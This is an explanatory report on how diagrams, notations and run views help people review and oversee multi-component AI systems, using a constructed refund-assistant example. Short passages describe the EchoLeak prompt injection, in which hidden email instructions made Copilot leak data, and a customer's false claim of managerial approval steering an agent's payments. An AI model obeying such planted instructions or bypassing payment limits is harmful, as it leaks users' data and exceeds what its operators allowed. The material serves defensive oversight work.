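# Diagrams and interactive views for human oversight of multi-component AI systems

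## What is a multi-component AI system, and what does a reviewer need to know about one?

A multi-component AI system is a deployed system in which one or more learned components work with ordinary software, data stores, tools and people. A learned component gets its behaviour from training. Examples are a language model (a program that produces text) and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). Many customer-service assistants, coding assistants and tools for handling insurance approvals are multi-component systems. A reviewer is anyone who must judge such a system: a developer hunting for a fault, a safety assessor, an auditor, a regulator, or a user who supervises the system while it works. Reviewers use diagrams of the system's parts and connections, and interactive views of what it did on a given occasion.

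Engineers also call these "compound AI systems", a term that *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) gives three reasons for building one: a single model uses the same computation for easy and hard requests, it cannot reliably do exact calculations or act on outside systems, and it lacks information from after its training. Developers therefore add a router that sends easy requests to a cheaper model, tools that calculate or carry out transactions, and a search step that fetches current documents. In three case studies, the compound systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single large models while cutting response time by up to 60% and cost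 by up to 71%.

Gravara and colleagues list only models, algorithms and tools as building blocks, but people are often part of the design of working systems. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the software takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. At one company, engineers must approve each action that the system recommends for the company's live infrastructure. Of the 22 respondents who gave a number of models, 59% reported more than one. That group is small and was drawn largely from the researchers' own networks and events between April and November 2025, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how developers build such systems.

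### Fixed pipelines and agents

Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* mainly distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, or fixed pipeline, programmers set the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries them out. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and calls tools to carry them out.

The model "chooses" tools through a loop run by ordinary code, which engineers call scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model the user's request and written descriptions of the available tools, and the model produces text. If that text names a tool and includes its inputs, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the code reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

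Pipelines are still common. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use predefined workflows. One team's insurance system always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model can make choices within each step but cannot change the sequence. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the agent in a fixed workflow as having no authority over the overall layout.

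Some designs fall in between. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes programs in which ordinary code keeps control, but a model's judgement can trigger a function that contains further model calls, so the graph of calls grows while the program runs. Other systems have an orchestrator, a component that plans the work and assigns it to other components. In Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, a lead agent assigns searches to several subordinate agents and combines their findings.

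A pipeline diagram shows a reviewer the order in which steps happen, apart from branches and retries, but an agent diagram shows only which steps are possible. Two runs of an agent on similar requests can take different steps.

### A constructed example: the refund assistant

The refund assistant is a constructed example. No company runs it, though its parts are ordinary enough: Anthropic's guide mentions both the sorting of refund requests and support agents that issue refunds. An online shop wants to settle refund requests by chat, and its system has seven components:

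- a chat front end, where the customer writes and reads;
- an intake classifier, a learned component that sorts each message by type;
- a language model acting as the agent, which an outside vendor hosts;
- a policy index, a searchable store of the shop's refund rules;
- an order database, with purchases, payments and earlier refunds;
- a payment tool, which sends money back to the customer;
- a human approver, a member of staff who decides on larger refunds.

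The shop's drawing has nine connections:

1. front end to classifier (the customer's message);
2. classifier to agent (the message and its type);
3. policy index to agent (passages from the rules);
4. order database to agent (the order record);
5. agent to front end (the reply);
6. agent to payment tool (refunds up to €100);
7. agent to approver (larger refunds);
8. approver to payment tool (larger refunds, once the approver accepts them);
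9. payment tool to order database (a record of the payment).

A reviewer can draw some conclusions even from this small drawing, if it is accurate. Payment orders come by two routes, connections 6 and 8. The agent can issue an €80 refund without a person's approval, but not a €300 one. When the approver accepts a refund, the payment is recorded in the order database, where the agent can read it and tell the customer. The drawing shows no connection for reporting a refusal. Either the shop forgot to draw one or its customers are never told of refusals, and a reviewer can't tell which from the drawing alone.

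### What reviewers ask

Six questions cover most of what a reviewer wants to know. The right-hand column lists who asks each one most often. The division is rough, and a developer will eventually ask all six.

| Question | In the constructed refund assistant | Who mostly asks |
|---|---|---|
| What parts exist? | Does a second model, missing from the drawing, filter the replies? | Governance staff, auditors |
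| What can reach what? | Can words typed by a customer influence a payment? | Security and safety assessors |
| Who can stop an action? | Can anyone halt an €80 refund after the agent has called the payment tool? | Supervising users, safety assessors, regulators |
| What happened in a given case? | Which rules and which order record did the agent receive before it paid? | Auditors, incident investigators |
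| Which part failed? | Did the classifier mislabel the message, did the index return an old rule, or did the agent misapply a current one? | Developers, incident investigators |
| What would happen in a new case? | What will the agent do when a customer claims that a manager has already agreed to €400? | Safety assessors, regulators, developers before a release |

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance, nearly all of whom agreed that the first step is an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, and where they run. A practitioner in healthcare explained why it also matters what each agent can access. Agents there usually run with the access rights of the employee who created them, so a colleague without clearance for patient records can obtain them by asking the agent. The fault lies in how the components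 are connected, since no single one has malfunctioned. Both authors work at Credo AI, which sells governance software, and their interviews are evidence of what practitioners want, not of what would help them.

It is hard to check from outside whether an agent can be stopped. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only documented option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The researchers reviewed documentation and did not test the controls, so some agents may have a working stop control that is undocumented. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, requiring records to establish who controlled each part of a workflow,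 what evidence that person had, and when intervention was still possible. In the constructed refund assistant, an approver who sees only the amount and the customer's name can stop a refund but has little basis for deciding whether to.

Reviewers' access limits what they can learn about a past case. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a preprint, proposes that auditors and regulators ask whether they can reconstruct what a system did without privileged access to the vendor, while operators ask whether to rely on an output, challenge it or escalate it. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot discussed in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), shows why access matters. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. An outsider can tell from the public advisories what went wrong overall, but to locate the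 fault more exactly, an investigator would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text and its outputs. Without them, the investigator can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

Developers can be in the same position with their own product. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) retells an episode from Anthropic's account of Claude Research. Users complained that the system missed information that was easy to find, and the team could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools. They found out after adding tracing to the live system. A diagram of the lead agent and its subordinates would have shown where the fault might be, but not which part was responsible.

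For new cases, practitioners mostly rely on people to check outputs. Of the 31 who answered Pan and colleagues' question on evaluation methods, 74% have experts, operators or users judge the results. Users who supervise a system do some of this checking during the run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers asked developers who use software agents how they intervene while an agent is running and which artifacts they inspect once it has finished.

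### Designed, deployed and observed structure

The structure of a multi-component AI system, or what is connected to what, can mean three things. The designed structure is the set of connections described in the documents, the deployed structure is the set made by the code and configuration, and the observed structure is the set used in recorded runs.

In the constructed refund assistant, the designers drew the €100 limit on connection 6. If that limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the payment tool accepts any amount, then the deployed structure contains a route for a €500 refund that bypasses the approver. The observed structure still matches the drawing if the agent has never made such a call. One recorded €500 payment without approval would disprove the drawing, but the drawing could still be wrong after a thousand runs without such a payment.

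*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examined how well the instruction files written for AI coding agents in open-source projects match the code. Of 41,090 statements about where files and folders are, an estimated 2.2% were real errors. Rules about which part of a program may use which other part were less reliable. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) did not hold on the day developers wrote them, usually because older code already violated them, and nearly all of those violations persisted. These are software projects, not customer-facing AI deployments, so the 18% is not an estimate for systems like the refund assistant. But "the agent may not pay out more than €100" is also a statement of what the team intends, so a reviewer has reason to trust it less than a list of parts.

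The gap can also open after launch. *REGAL* (2026) uses the term "tool drift" for cases in which a tool's code and the description the model receives change separately. If the shop's programmers changed the payment tool to refund postage as well, without updating its description, every box and arrow in the diagram would still be correct, but the agent would have wrong information about what the tool does. One defence against outdated diagrams is a traceability link, which points from an item in a diagram to the code, configuration or record that proves it exists. For connection 6, a reviewer following the link might find the line of code that enforces the limit, or discover that there is no such line.

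### Structural diagrams and run views

A structural diagram shows a system's components and the connections between them, independent of any one run. A widely used form is the data flow diagram, which shows external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them. It is relevant to the questions about parts, reach and stopping points.

To review a past case, a reviewer needs a trace, the time-ordered record of messages, model calls and tool calls in one run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that traces range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with branches running at the same time. Reviewers therefore use a run view, an interface that displays a trace as a list, timeline, graph or layered summary. Elsayed and Jones found that practitioners asked for inventories and dependency graphs at design time and decision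 traces at run time.

A reviewer can't directly answer the question about a new case from either kind of picture. Replay comes closer, because the reviewer restarts a run from a saved point, often after changing one message or component, and watches what follows. In the constructed refund assistant, the reviewer could restart just before an €80 payment, remove the customer's claim that a manager had agreed, and see whether the agent still pays. Ezell and colleagues list what a faithful reconstruction needs, including the complete inputs, the exact model version and settings such as the random seed. A shop that rents its model from a vendor may not have all of these.

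Opacity means that a reviewer cannot learn how a part works or why it acted. It has three causes. First, the part may be learned through training. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes explainability as unfinished work, particularly for the language models inside agents, and this limits even a vendor with full access to its own model. Second, information about the part may be withheld. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 20 teams use closed models, and *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an external model is a black box to the organisation that builds on it. Third, there may be no record of what happened. According to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), monitoring seldom covers changes to prompts or the cutting of text that exceeds a model's input limit, and Ezell and colleagues note that some customers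 have agreements under which the vendor stores no data by default. All three causes can affect a single €80 refund from the constructed assistant, if the shop kept no copy of the policy passage that the agent received and the vendor will not disclose which model version ran that day. Logging would have preserved the passage, and a contract might oblige the vendor to name the version, but neither would explain why training produced a model that makes that payment in response to that input.

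## How can the structure of such a system be drawn?

So far, the drawing of the refund assistant has used plain boxes and arrows, so the text had to explain that one box is a database and another is a person. A notation gives each shape and line a fixed meaning, so readers need fewer explanations and are more likely to notice that something is missing. Security engineers draw data flow diagrams, many software architects use C4, and researchers who combine machine learning with logical rules have a notation called boxology. Data flow diagrams and C4 are older than today's language models and have no symbol for a learned component. Boxology has one, but it lacks symbols for many of the ordinary parts around it.

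### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram has four symbols. A rectangle stands for an external entity, which is a person or outside system that sends or receives data. A circle or rounded box stands for a process, which changes data or passes it on. Two parallel lines stand for a data store, and a labelled arrow stands for a flow. Systems analysts have used these diagrams since the 1970s to plan business software.

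Security engineers later added a dashed line, called a trust boundary, wherever data passes between parties or between parts of a system with different privileges. They check each flow in the diagram for what could go wrong, especially where it crosses a boundary. STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, lists six threats: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

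Most of the constructed refund assistant is easy to draw this way. The customer and the human approver are external entities because they are outside the software. The policy index and the order database are data stores, and the front end, the classifier and the payment tool are processes.

The agent is harder. The shop's drawing has one box for it, but an agent consists of a language model and the scaffolding that runs its tools. Suppose the shop runs the scaffolding and the vendor runs the model. A boundary between shop and vendor then has to pass through the middle of the box, so the box becomes two processes. The diagram now has thirteen flows: the original nine, with the scaffolding in the agent's place, two between the customer and the front end, and two between the scaffolding and the model. It has three trust boundaries:

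- the customer boundary, where the customer's words come in and the reply goes out;
- the vendor boundary, where the prompt goes out and the model's text comes back;
- the payment boundary, around the payment tool and the order database, where connections 6 and 8 bring payment orders in and connection 4 carries order records out.

Unlike the shop's own drawing, this shows a reviewer that order records leave the shop because the scaffolding puts them into the prompt. It also shows that the scaffolding is the last piece of the shop's software before the payment boundary on connection 6, so a check on the €100 limit belongs either in the scaffolding or in the payment tool.

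The reviewer can also trace the customer's words from the front end through the classifier, the scaffolding and the model to the payment tool. In ordinary software, a programmer can often prove that a certain input never affects a certain output. With a language model, the reviewer has to assume that anything in the prompt can affect anything in the reply, because the shop's instructions, the policy passages and the customer's message all arrive as one text. The EchoLeak attack exploited this by hiding instructions in an email. The diagram therefore overestimates influence, and some of the routes it shows may never carry an attack, but this is safer than leaving out a route that could.

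Data flow diagrams leave out the order of events and the conditions under which they happen, so the €100 limit is visible only if someone writes it on the arrow. The classifier and the payment tool are drawn as identical circles, even though the payment tool follows its code and nobody wrote down how the classifier sorts messages. The approver's power to refuse a refund has no symbol and appears, at best, as another flow.

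### The four levels of C4

A data flow diagram of a large system soon becomes crowded. The C4 model, developed by the software architect Simon Brown, deals with this by using separate diagrams for four levels of detail.

| Level | What the drawing contains | In the constructed refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System context | The whole system as one box, with its users and neighbouring systems | The assistant, the customer, the approver and the vendor's model service |
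| Container | Each separately running program or data store | Front end, classifier, scaffolding, policy index, order database, payment tool |
| Component | The parts inside one container | Within the scaffolding: the part that assembles the prompt, the part that reads tool calls, the check on the limit |
| Code | The functions or classes inside one component | The function that compares the amount with €100 |

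Supplementary diagrams show how the parts interact in one scenario and on which machines they run.

A reviewer can use the levels to work out where to look for a safeguard. If the shop enforces its limit in the scaffolding, the limit appears as a box at the component level and a function at the code level. A limit that exists only as a sentence in the prompt can't be drawn at either level, and a careful drafter will notice that it is missing.

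C4 works less well for learned components because it treats every box as ordinary code with predictable behaviour and a stable interface. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) criticise this assumption in *RAD-AI*. One of their examples is Michelangelo, Uber's machine-learning platform, which has a feature store, a shared collection of more than 20,000 prepared inputs for models. In a standard C4 diagram, this store looks like any other database, although changing one entry can alter the behaviour of many models. Similarly, a code-level diagram of the refund assistant's classifier shows the program that loads the trained model but not how the model sorts messages.

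### RAD-AI's labels, overlay and boundary

RAD-AI extends C4 and arc42, a twelve-section template for written descriptions of software architecture. Existing drawings and documents stay valid, and a team can adopt the additions one at a time. Three of the additions concern diagrams.

The simplest option is RAD-AI's set of five labels for boxes: ML Model, Data Pipeline, Feature Store, Monitor and Human-in-the-Loop. In the constructed refund assistant example, the approver is labeled Human-in-the-Loop, and the classifier and the vendor's language model are both labeled ML Model. These labels are better than none, but they put a classifier that picks one of a few message types in the same class as a language model that writes text and requests payments. Larsen and Moghaddam designed RAD-AI for older kinds of machine learning and leave language models, including prompt changes and document retrieval,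 to future work.

The data-lineage overlay is a layer of dotted arrows on top of a C4 drawing. It shows the path data takes from its source, through each transformation, to the model that uses it, along with the expected format, how fresh the data must be and how private it is. Larsen and Moghaddam tried it on an invented city transport network with four AI components. If the component that detects anomalies becomes less accurate over time, it raises false safety alerts, which make the route planner divert vehicles unnecessarily. The overlay shows the path such a fault would take from one transport operator to another. For the refund assistant, the overlay could include a requirement that the policy index be no more than a day behind the shop's published rules. An investigator could then check the index against that requirement, but only a record could establish whether the index met it on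 a given day.

The third addition is the non-determinism boundary, a dashed line between a system's predictable parts and its probabilistic ones. The term "non-determinism" is loose, because the route planner in the transport example uses gradient-boosted trees, which give the same output for the same input once trained. In practice the line separates learned components from ordinary software, so a person belongs on neither side.

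Each boundary carries a short contract, of which the paper has two versions. As part of the written template, the contract has four items:

- the type of output (a category, a number or generated content);
- a confidence specification, such as a minimum precision;
- how often the team updates the model;
- the fallback, for example a fixed rule or a hand-over to a person.

For the diagram, Larsen and Moghaddam list three items for what they describe as the same contract: confidence, fallback and a "degradation profile". The four-item list has no degradation profile, so a team that adopts RAD-AI would have to choose a version or write down all five items.

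On connection 6 of the constructed refund assistant, a four-item contract might read: generated content; the right decision in at least 98% of the shop's test cases; updated whenever the vendor replaces the model; on failure, pass the request to the approver. Writing this contract would help the shop, because it would have to run tests to fill in the second item and ask its vendor to fill in the third. But the contract has no item for the largest amount the agent may pay, which is the first thing a reviewer would want to know about that connection. The 98% figure also doesn't explain why the model fails in the remaining cases.

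### What RAD-AI's scores measure

Larsen and Moghaddam recruited six software-architecture practitioners to assess standard arc42, standard C4 and the RAD-AI version of each against the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The researchers divided this documentation into ten categories. For each category, a practitioner gave a framework 0 if it had no section for the information, 1 if it had a section without AI-specific detail, and 2 if it had a section or artifact dedicated to the information, for a maximum total of 20.

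Standard arc42 averaged 7.3 and the extended version 18.5. For C4, the average rose from 5.2 to 14.6. The six raters agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The scale measures whether a template has a place for the information, so an empty form with the right headings would score as well as a full one. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that it does not measure whether a completed document would satisfy the law. They also acknowledge that the test was somewhat circular, since they used the same list of gaps to design RAD-AI and to evaluate it.

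The extended C4 result of 14.6 is more relevant to diagrams than the extended arc42 result of 18.5, because arc42 is a template that consists largely of text and tables. For example, the most common score for human oversight was 0 under both standard frameworks, 2 under extended arc42 and 1 under extended C4. Extended arc42 has a table in which a team records, for each AI component, the method of oversight, the threshold for acceptance, how often someone checks it and who is responsible. The extended C4 diagrams have a label that marks where the person is.

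The researchers also used public documentation to describe two working platforms, Uber's Michelangelo and Netflix's Metaflow. They checked ten concerns, such as how a team detects that a model has become less accurate. For both platforms, the standard frameworks captured none of the ten fully and two in part, while RAD-AI captured eight fully and two in part. Larsen and Moghaddam call the two patterns of gaps identical and conclude that the frameworks are at fault. However, only the totals are identical. The standard frameworks partly captured the tracking of technical debt only for Uber, and the origin of data only for Netflix. The conclusion is still plausible, since neither framework was designed with such concerns in mind, but the evidence for it comes from only two platforms, both assessed by RAD-AI's own designers.

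### Boxology

Boxology started as a way to sort research papers. In *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019) wanted to compare systems that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to facts, but the literature described similar systems in very different vocabularies. Boxology leaves out the algorithms and shows only how the parts of a system fit together.

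In van Harmelen and ten Teije's patterns, ovals stand for processes and boxes for their inputs and outputs. An oval marked "ML" learns from examples, and one marked "KR" (for knowledge representation) reasons from explicit knowledge. Boxes are marked either "data", such as images or text, or "sym", such as logical statements. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is drawn as a chain of five elements: data, ML, sym, KR, sym. A learned component evaluates positions, and a conventional search uses the results to pick a move. Van Harmelen and ten Teije checked their patterns against more than 50 papers and report that every system fitted one of the patterns. They left the role of people for later work.

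A 2021 extension added shapes that matter to a reviewer. van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, use four:

- rectangles for instances, which are either data or symbols;
- hexagons for models, either statistical (such as a neural network) or semantic (such as a set of rules);
- ovals for processes, which generate, transform or infer;
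- triangles for actors, such as people, robots or software agents.

Because the model has its own shape, a diagram can show training and use as separate steps. In one elementary pattern, data flows into a "train" oval, which produces a model. In another, that model and a new item of data flow into an "infer" oval, which produces a conclusion. The extension has more than 15 patterns made from such pieces, including the elementary ones.

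Van Bekkum and colleagues use the label "deduce" for any step that applies a general model to a particular case, including a neural network classifying a picture. This can mislead newcomers, because an oval labelled "deduce" doesn't necessarily represent a logical deduction.

The notation is useful for showing where an explanation comes from. In one pattern, a trained model labels an image, and a separate reasoning system takes the image and the label and works out a justification from background knowledge. The arrows show that this second system receives nothing from inside the model. Van Bekkum and colleagues stress that the justification need not reflect how the model arrived at the label. If the shop added a component that wrote a reason for each refund decision, a boxology drawing would show a reviewer whether that component had any access to the agent's workings or was only writing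 a plausible explanation afterwards.

According to *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), the existing patterns let a model infer only symbols or other models, so they couldn't describe a language model, which reads and writes text. *Design Patterns for Large Language Model Based Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (de Boer, Smit and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a generative model, which infers new data from data.

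Handschuh and colleagues use this version to draw thirteen ways of coupling a language model with executable rules. In one, "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the model suggests an action, and rules accept it or refuse it with a reason. The refund assistant ought to work much like this. The researchers found three things that boxes and arrows could not express. The notation does not show which part triggers which, so they added dashed arrows for requests. It does not distinguish a proposed statement from an accepted or refused one, so they wrote the status under the box. It can show a loop, but not the limit on repetitions. Because an agent is a loop, this last gap leaves out much of what a reviewer would like to know about an agent.

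Most of the evidence for boxology concerns the range of designs it can represent. For example, *A Boxology-Based Analysis of Design Patterns for Neuro-Symbolic Medical Decision Making Systems* (Ng, ten Teije and van Harmelen, 2025) took five types of medical system that other researchers had described in words and informal sketches, and refined them across 68 systems from the literature. This is decent evidence of range, but the evidence that the notation helps anyone is weaker. Van Bekkum and colleagues tried it in two projects. In one, which matched job vacancies with CVs, the team had begun with a large picture that blurred the distinction between processes and data, and the researchers found the boxology version easier to read and discuss. In the other, which involved a robot choosing its next action, the drawing helped them see that two components had the same structure, but both findings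 are the designers' own impressions.

### BEAM: risks on the drawing

In *Towards Supporting AI System Engineering with an Extended Boxology Notation*, Ekaputra, Prock and Kiesling turned boxology into a tool for engineers. Their Boxology Extended Annotation Model, or BEAM, adds containers that group parts, free-text notes, and descriptions of the system and its context. It also adds five kinds of risk annotation: the risk, its source, its direct consequence, its impact on people or organisations, and the control meant to reduce the risk. A drafter can attach these annotations to particular parts of the drawing or to one another.

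BEAM distinguishes where a risk originates from where it does harm. In the constructed example of the refund assistant, the person drawing the diagram could attach the source "customer's message contains instructions" to the message and the risk "unjustified refund" to the payment. The consequence is that the shop pays money it does not owe, the impact is a financial loss, and the control is the approver. Ekaputra and colleagues provide the symbols as a library for the free drawing program draw.io, where a reader can hide the risk layer or collapse a container.

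BEAM also has a machine-readable version that software can search. One sample query lists every risk without a control. At present a specialist has to convert the drawing into this form by hand. The query can also miss a risk that is controlled on only some routes. In the refund assistant, the risk "unjustified refund" has a control, the approver, so the query would not list it, even though refunds on connection 6 never reach the approver. The query would list this gap only if the drafter split the risk in two, one for each route, and a drafter who thought to do that would already know about the gap.

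Ekaputra and colleagues evaluated BEAM in two settings. Over two semesters, teams of data science students used it to document projects for companies, producing about 25 models. In a small survey, students, teachers and company partners mildly agreed that BEAM was useful and easy to use, with both averaging 3 on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). They agreed more strongly that it was valuable for discussing solutions, with an average of 2.

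The researchers also held workshops with seven companies. In two, researchers and company staff built the model from scratch in half a day. In the other five, the researchers had drawn a first version before the session, so those workshops are weak evidence of whether a company could manage alone. Participants reported that BEAM helped them communicate the design and made them more aware of risks. Nobody in either setting had to answer a question with a known answer, such as which risk lacked a control. Ekaputra and colleagues add that drawing a very large system by hand may be impractical, and they would like software to generate the models from code.

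### Does boxology allow several drawings of one system?

Handschuh and colleagues repeat an objection they credit to de Boer and colleagues, that the notation often yields several drawings of the same system. If that is right, a reviewer with two different drawings can't tell whether they show different systems or whether two people drew the same system differently.

The notation's history supports the objection. In 2019, van Harmelen and ten Teije used a system that predicts colorectal cancer from medical records to illustrate a pattern in which the software first condenses raw records into symbols. Two years later, van Bekkum and colleagues, including both of them, put the same system under another pattern, learning with prior knowledge. The drawing of programs that extract a structured vocabulary from text also changed, from one learning step in 2019 to two inference steps in 2021. The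 systems themselves had not changed, though changes to the notation's symbols may account for part of the difference.

The constructed refund assistant gives the same result. Here is a short drawing of how it reaches a payment:

1. The customer's message, the policy passages (data) and the order record (symbols) flow into an "infer" oval.
2. A hexagon for the language model also points to that oval.
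3. A payment order (symbols) comes out.

A longer drawing has the same start, but continues differently:

1. The oval produces text (data).
2. A "transform" oval, which is the scaffolding, turns the text into a proposed refund (symbols).
3. Another "infer" oval applies a hexagon that contains the €100 rule.
4. The result is either an accepted refund or a referral to a triangle, the approver.

Both follow the notation. The short one contains no check on the amount, and a reader cannot tell whether the shop has no check or the drafter left it out to simplify. So the objection holds, and here it affects the question a safety assessor would most want answered.

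Drafters can also draw the same system differently in other notations, so this objection counts less against boxology in particular. In the data flow diagram above, a different drafter could have treated the vendor's model as an external entity instead of a process, and the shop itself had drawn the agent as one box where there should have been two. C4 reduces the problem by making drafters state the level of detail. Boxology has no levels, and it also requires drafters to distinguish data from symbols, a distinction that van Harmelen and ten Teije admitted they couldn't define crisply. Van Bekkum and colleagues later adopted a test. A symbol must refer to something, must be either simple or composed of other symbols according to rules, and must be open to operations that produce new symbols. A parsed instruction to pay €80 on a certain order passes because it refers to an order and the limit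 rule can operate on it, but the model's raw text doesn't clearly pass, so the test favours the longer drawing.

A team's own drawing conventions help more. Handschuh and colleagues always draw a language model's reply as data and always put a transformation between it and any symbol. A team that adopted this convention could reject the short drawing as a mistake. They also pair each boxology drawing with a "rule graph", which a script generates from the program, with each rule labelled by its line number. In the rule graph, a check that doesn't affect the outcome appears as a box with no outgoing arrow.

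Boxology's conventions make the drafter show whether a rule is in the code or in the prompt, which data flow diagrams and C4 leave open. If the €100 limit is in the code, the drafter draws a hexagon with a rule in it. If the limit is a sentence in the prompt, the drafter has to draw it as text, in a rectangle that feeds into the language model alongside the customer's message. Handschuh and colleagues call this second arrangement "Prose Policy" and list it as a failure pattern, because nobody can test such a rule separately or tell which sentence an answer followed.

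### Which reviewer's questions each drawing answers

The two drawings of the refund assistant are useful for different questions. The last column lists what C4, RAD-AI or BEAM would add.

| Question | Data flow diagram with trust boundaries | Boxology, longer drawing | What other notations add |
|---|---|---|---|
| What parts exist? | All programs, stores and people, without marking which parts are learned | Learned models, rules and people; no natural symbol for the front end or the payment tool | C4 separates levels of detail; RAD-AI labels learned parts |
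| What can reach what? | Yes, including which flows cross to the vendor or into payments | The route of the data, but not which company runs each part | RAD-AI notes how fresh and how private the data is |
| Who can stop an action? | Connection 6 bypasses the approver | Whether a rule or a person stands between proposal and acceptance | BEAM attaches controls to parts |
| What happened in a given case? | No | No | C4 can show an intended sequence, not a recorded one |
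| Which part failed? | A list of suspects | A list of suspects, with misread text separate from a misapplied rule | RAD-AI's contracts give a standard for each learned part |
| What would happen in a new case? | Which routes are open | Which steps depend on a trained model and which on a rule | RAD-AI's contracts give an expected success rate |

Boxology's weakness in this comparison is that it has no process for sending the payment. Its processes only generate, transform or infer. The drawing of the robot example has the same gap, as it ends when the robot has chosen an action and leaves out the movement. A notation for classifying research systems might not need to show actions in the world, but a reviewer of an agent usually cares about them most.

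A security assessor reviewing the refund assistant would do best to start with the data flow diagram, because most of the assessor's questions are about data crossing into the payment tool and out to the vendor. A boxology drawing is then worth making only for the steps from the model's reply to the accepted refund, where it matters whether a rule or a trained model makes the decision. Drawing the whole assistant in boxology would take longer and mostly repeat the data flow diagram with less suitable symbols.

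## Do structural diagrams help reviewers reach correct answers?

The data flow diagram of the refund assistant shows that connection 6 bypasses the approver, but a reviewer could overlook this in the diagram or find it just as easily in a written list. A diagram is worth drawing only if people who have it answer more questions correctly than people who don't. There is a good theoretical reason to expect that they do, and one experiment tested this directly with questions about software security.

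### Why a drawing might beat a list

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, observe that a text and a diagram can contain the same information but require very different amounts of work. They divide the work into search (finding the facts that belong together), recognition (noticing that those facts fit a rule the reader knows) and inference (applying the rule). Related facts may be far apart in a text, whereas a diagram puts the facts about one object in one place, often beside the next relevant fact.

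Larkin and Simon's first example is a puzzle with three pulleys and two weights, in which the solver must find the ratio of the weights. They wrote the necessary physics as a set of rules and counted how many items a simple program would have to look at. When the puzzle was written as a list, the program had to look at 138 items over the seven steps of the solution. When the same items were indexed by their position in a drawing, it only moved from each part to a neighbouring one and needed almost no search. The two steps that required the most searching in the list version, with 25 and 31 items, were those in which the program had to check that no other rope held up a weight.

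Reviewers often need to rule things out in this way. Suppose a reviewer wants to know everything that can trigger a payment in the constructed refund assistant. Connections 6 and 8 in the list give the answer, but the reviewer has to read all nine to be sure there isn't a third. On a drawing, the reviewer finds the payment tool and counts the arrows pointing to it.

Diagrams also help with recognition. A smooth curve is much easier to see in a set of plotted points than in a table of coordinates. A drawing can also make explicit facts that the text leaves out. For example, a drawing of a line crossing two parallel lines shows eight angles, even if the sentence describing it mentions none.

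Larkin and Simon counted the steps of a model rather than measuring people, and they say a diagram helps only readers who already have rules for using it. A chess expert sees an open file, a column of empty squares leading towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only individual empty squares. Similarly, a security engineer might see an unchecked flow across a trust boundary where a manager sees an arrow. In a passage quoted in the blog post *problem representation* (2014), they add that every diagram makes some inferences easy, but nothing ensures that these are the useful ones. The shop's drawing makes it easy to see that the agent has the most connections, but that doesn't help much in judging whether its payments are safe.

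### How large a drawing can become

Readers can count the arrows at a box only if they can tell the arrows apart. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on node-link graphs (dots joined by lines), found that researchers had rarely examined directly how complex a graph can get before people can't read it. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues set out to measure this in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020). They showed 42 graphs of 25 to 175 nodes to 22 people with a background in computer science, and asked how many nodes lay on the shortest path between two highlighted ones. Participants could answer "unsure" but couldn't interact with the graph.

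In sparse graphs, with two lines per node, more than half of the answers were wrong or "unsure" when there were 100 or more nodes. With four lines per node, this happened at 75 or more nodes, and with six, at 50 or more. In the densest graphs with 75 nodes or more, participants did about as well as if they had guessed.

The researchers also recorded brain activity and pupil size as signs of mental effort. Most of these measures rose with difficulty and then fell for the hardest graphs, even though the researchers had excluded "unsure" answers. They suspect that participants had stopped trying. If so, a reviewer who has given up on tracing a route through a large diagram may still submit an answer, and people reading it would not know that the reviewer had given up.

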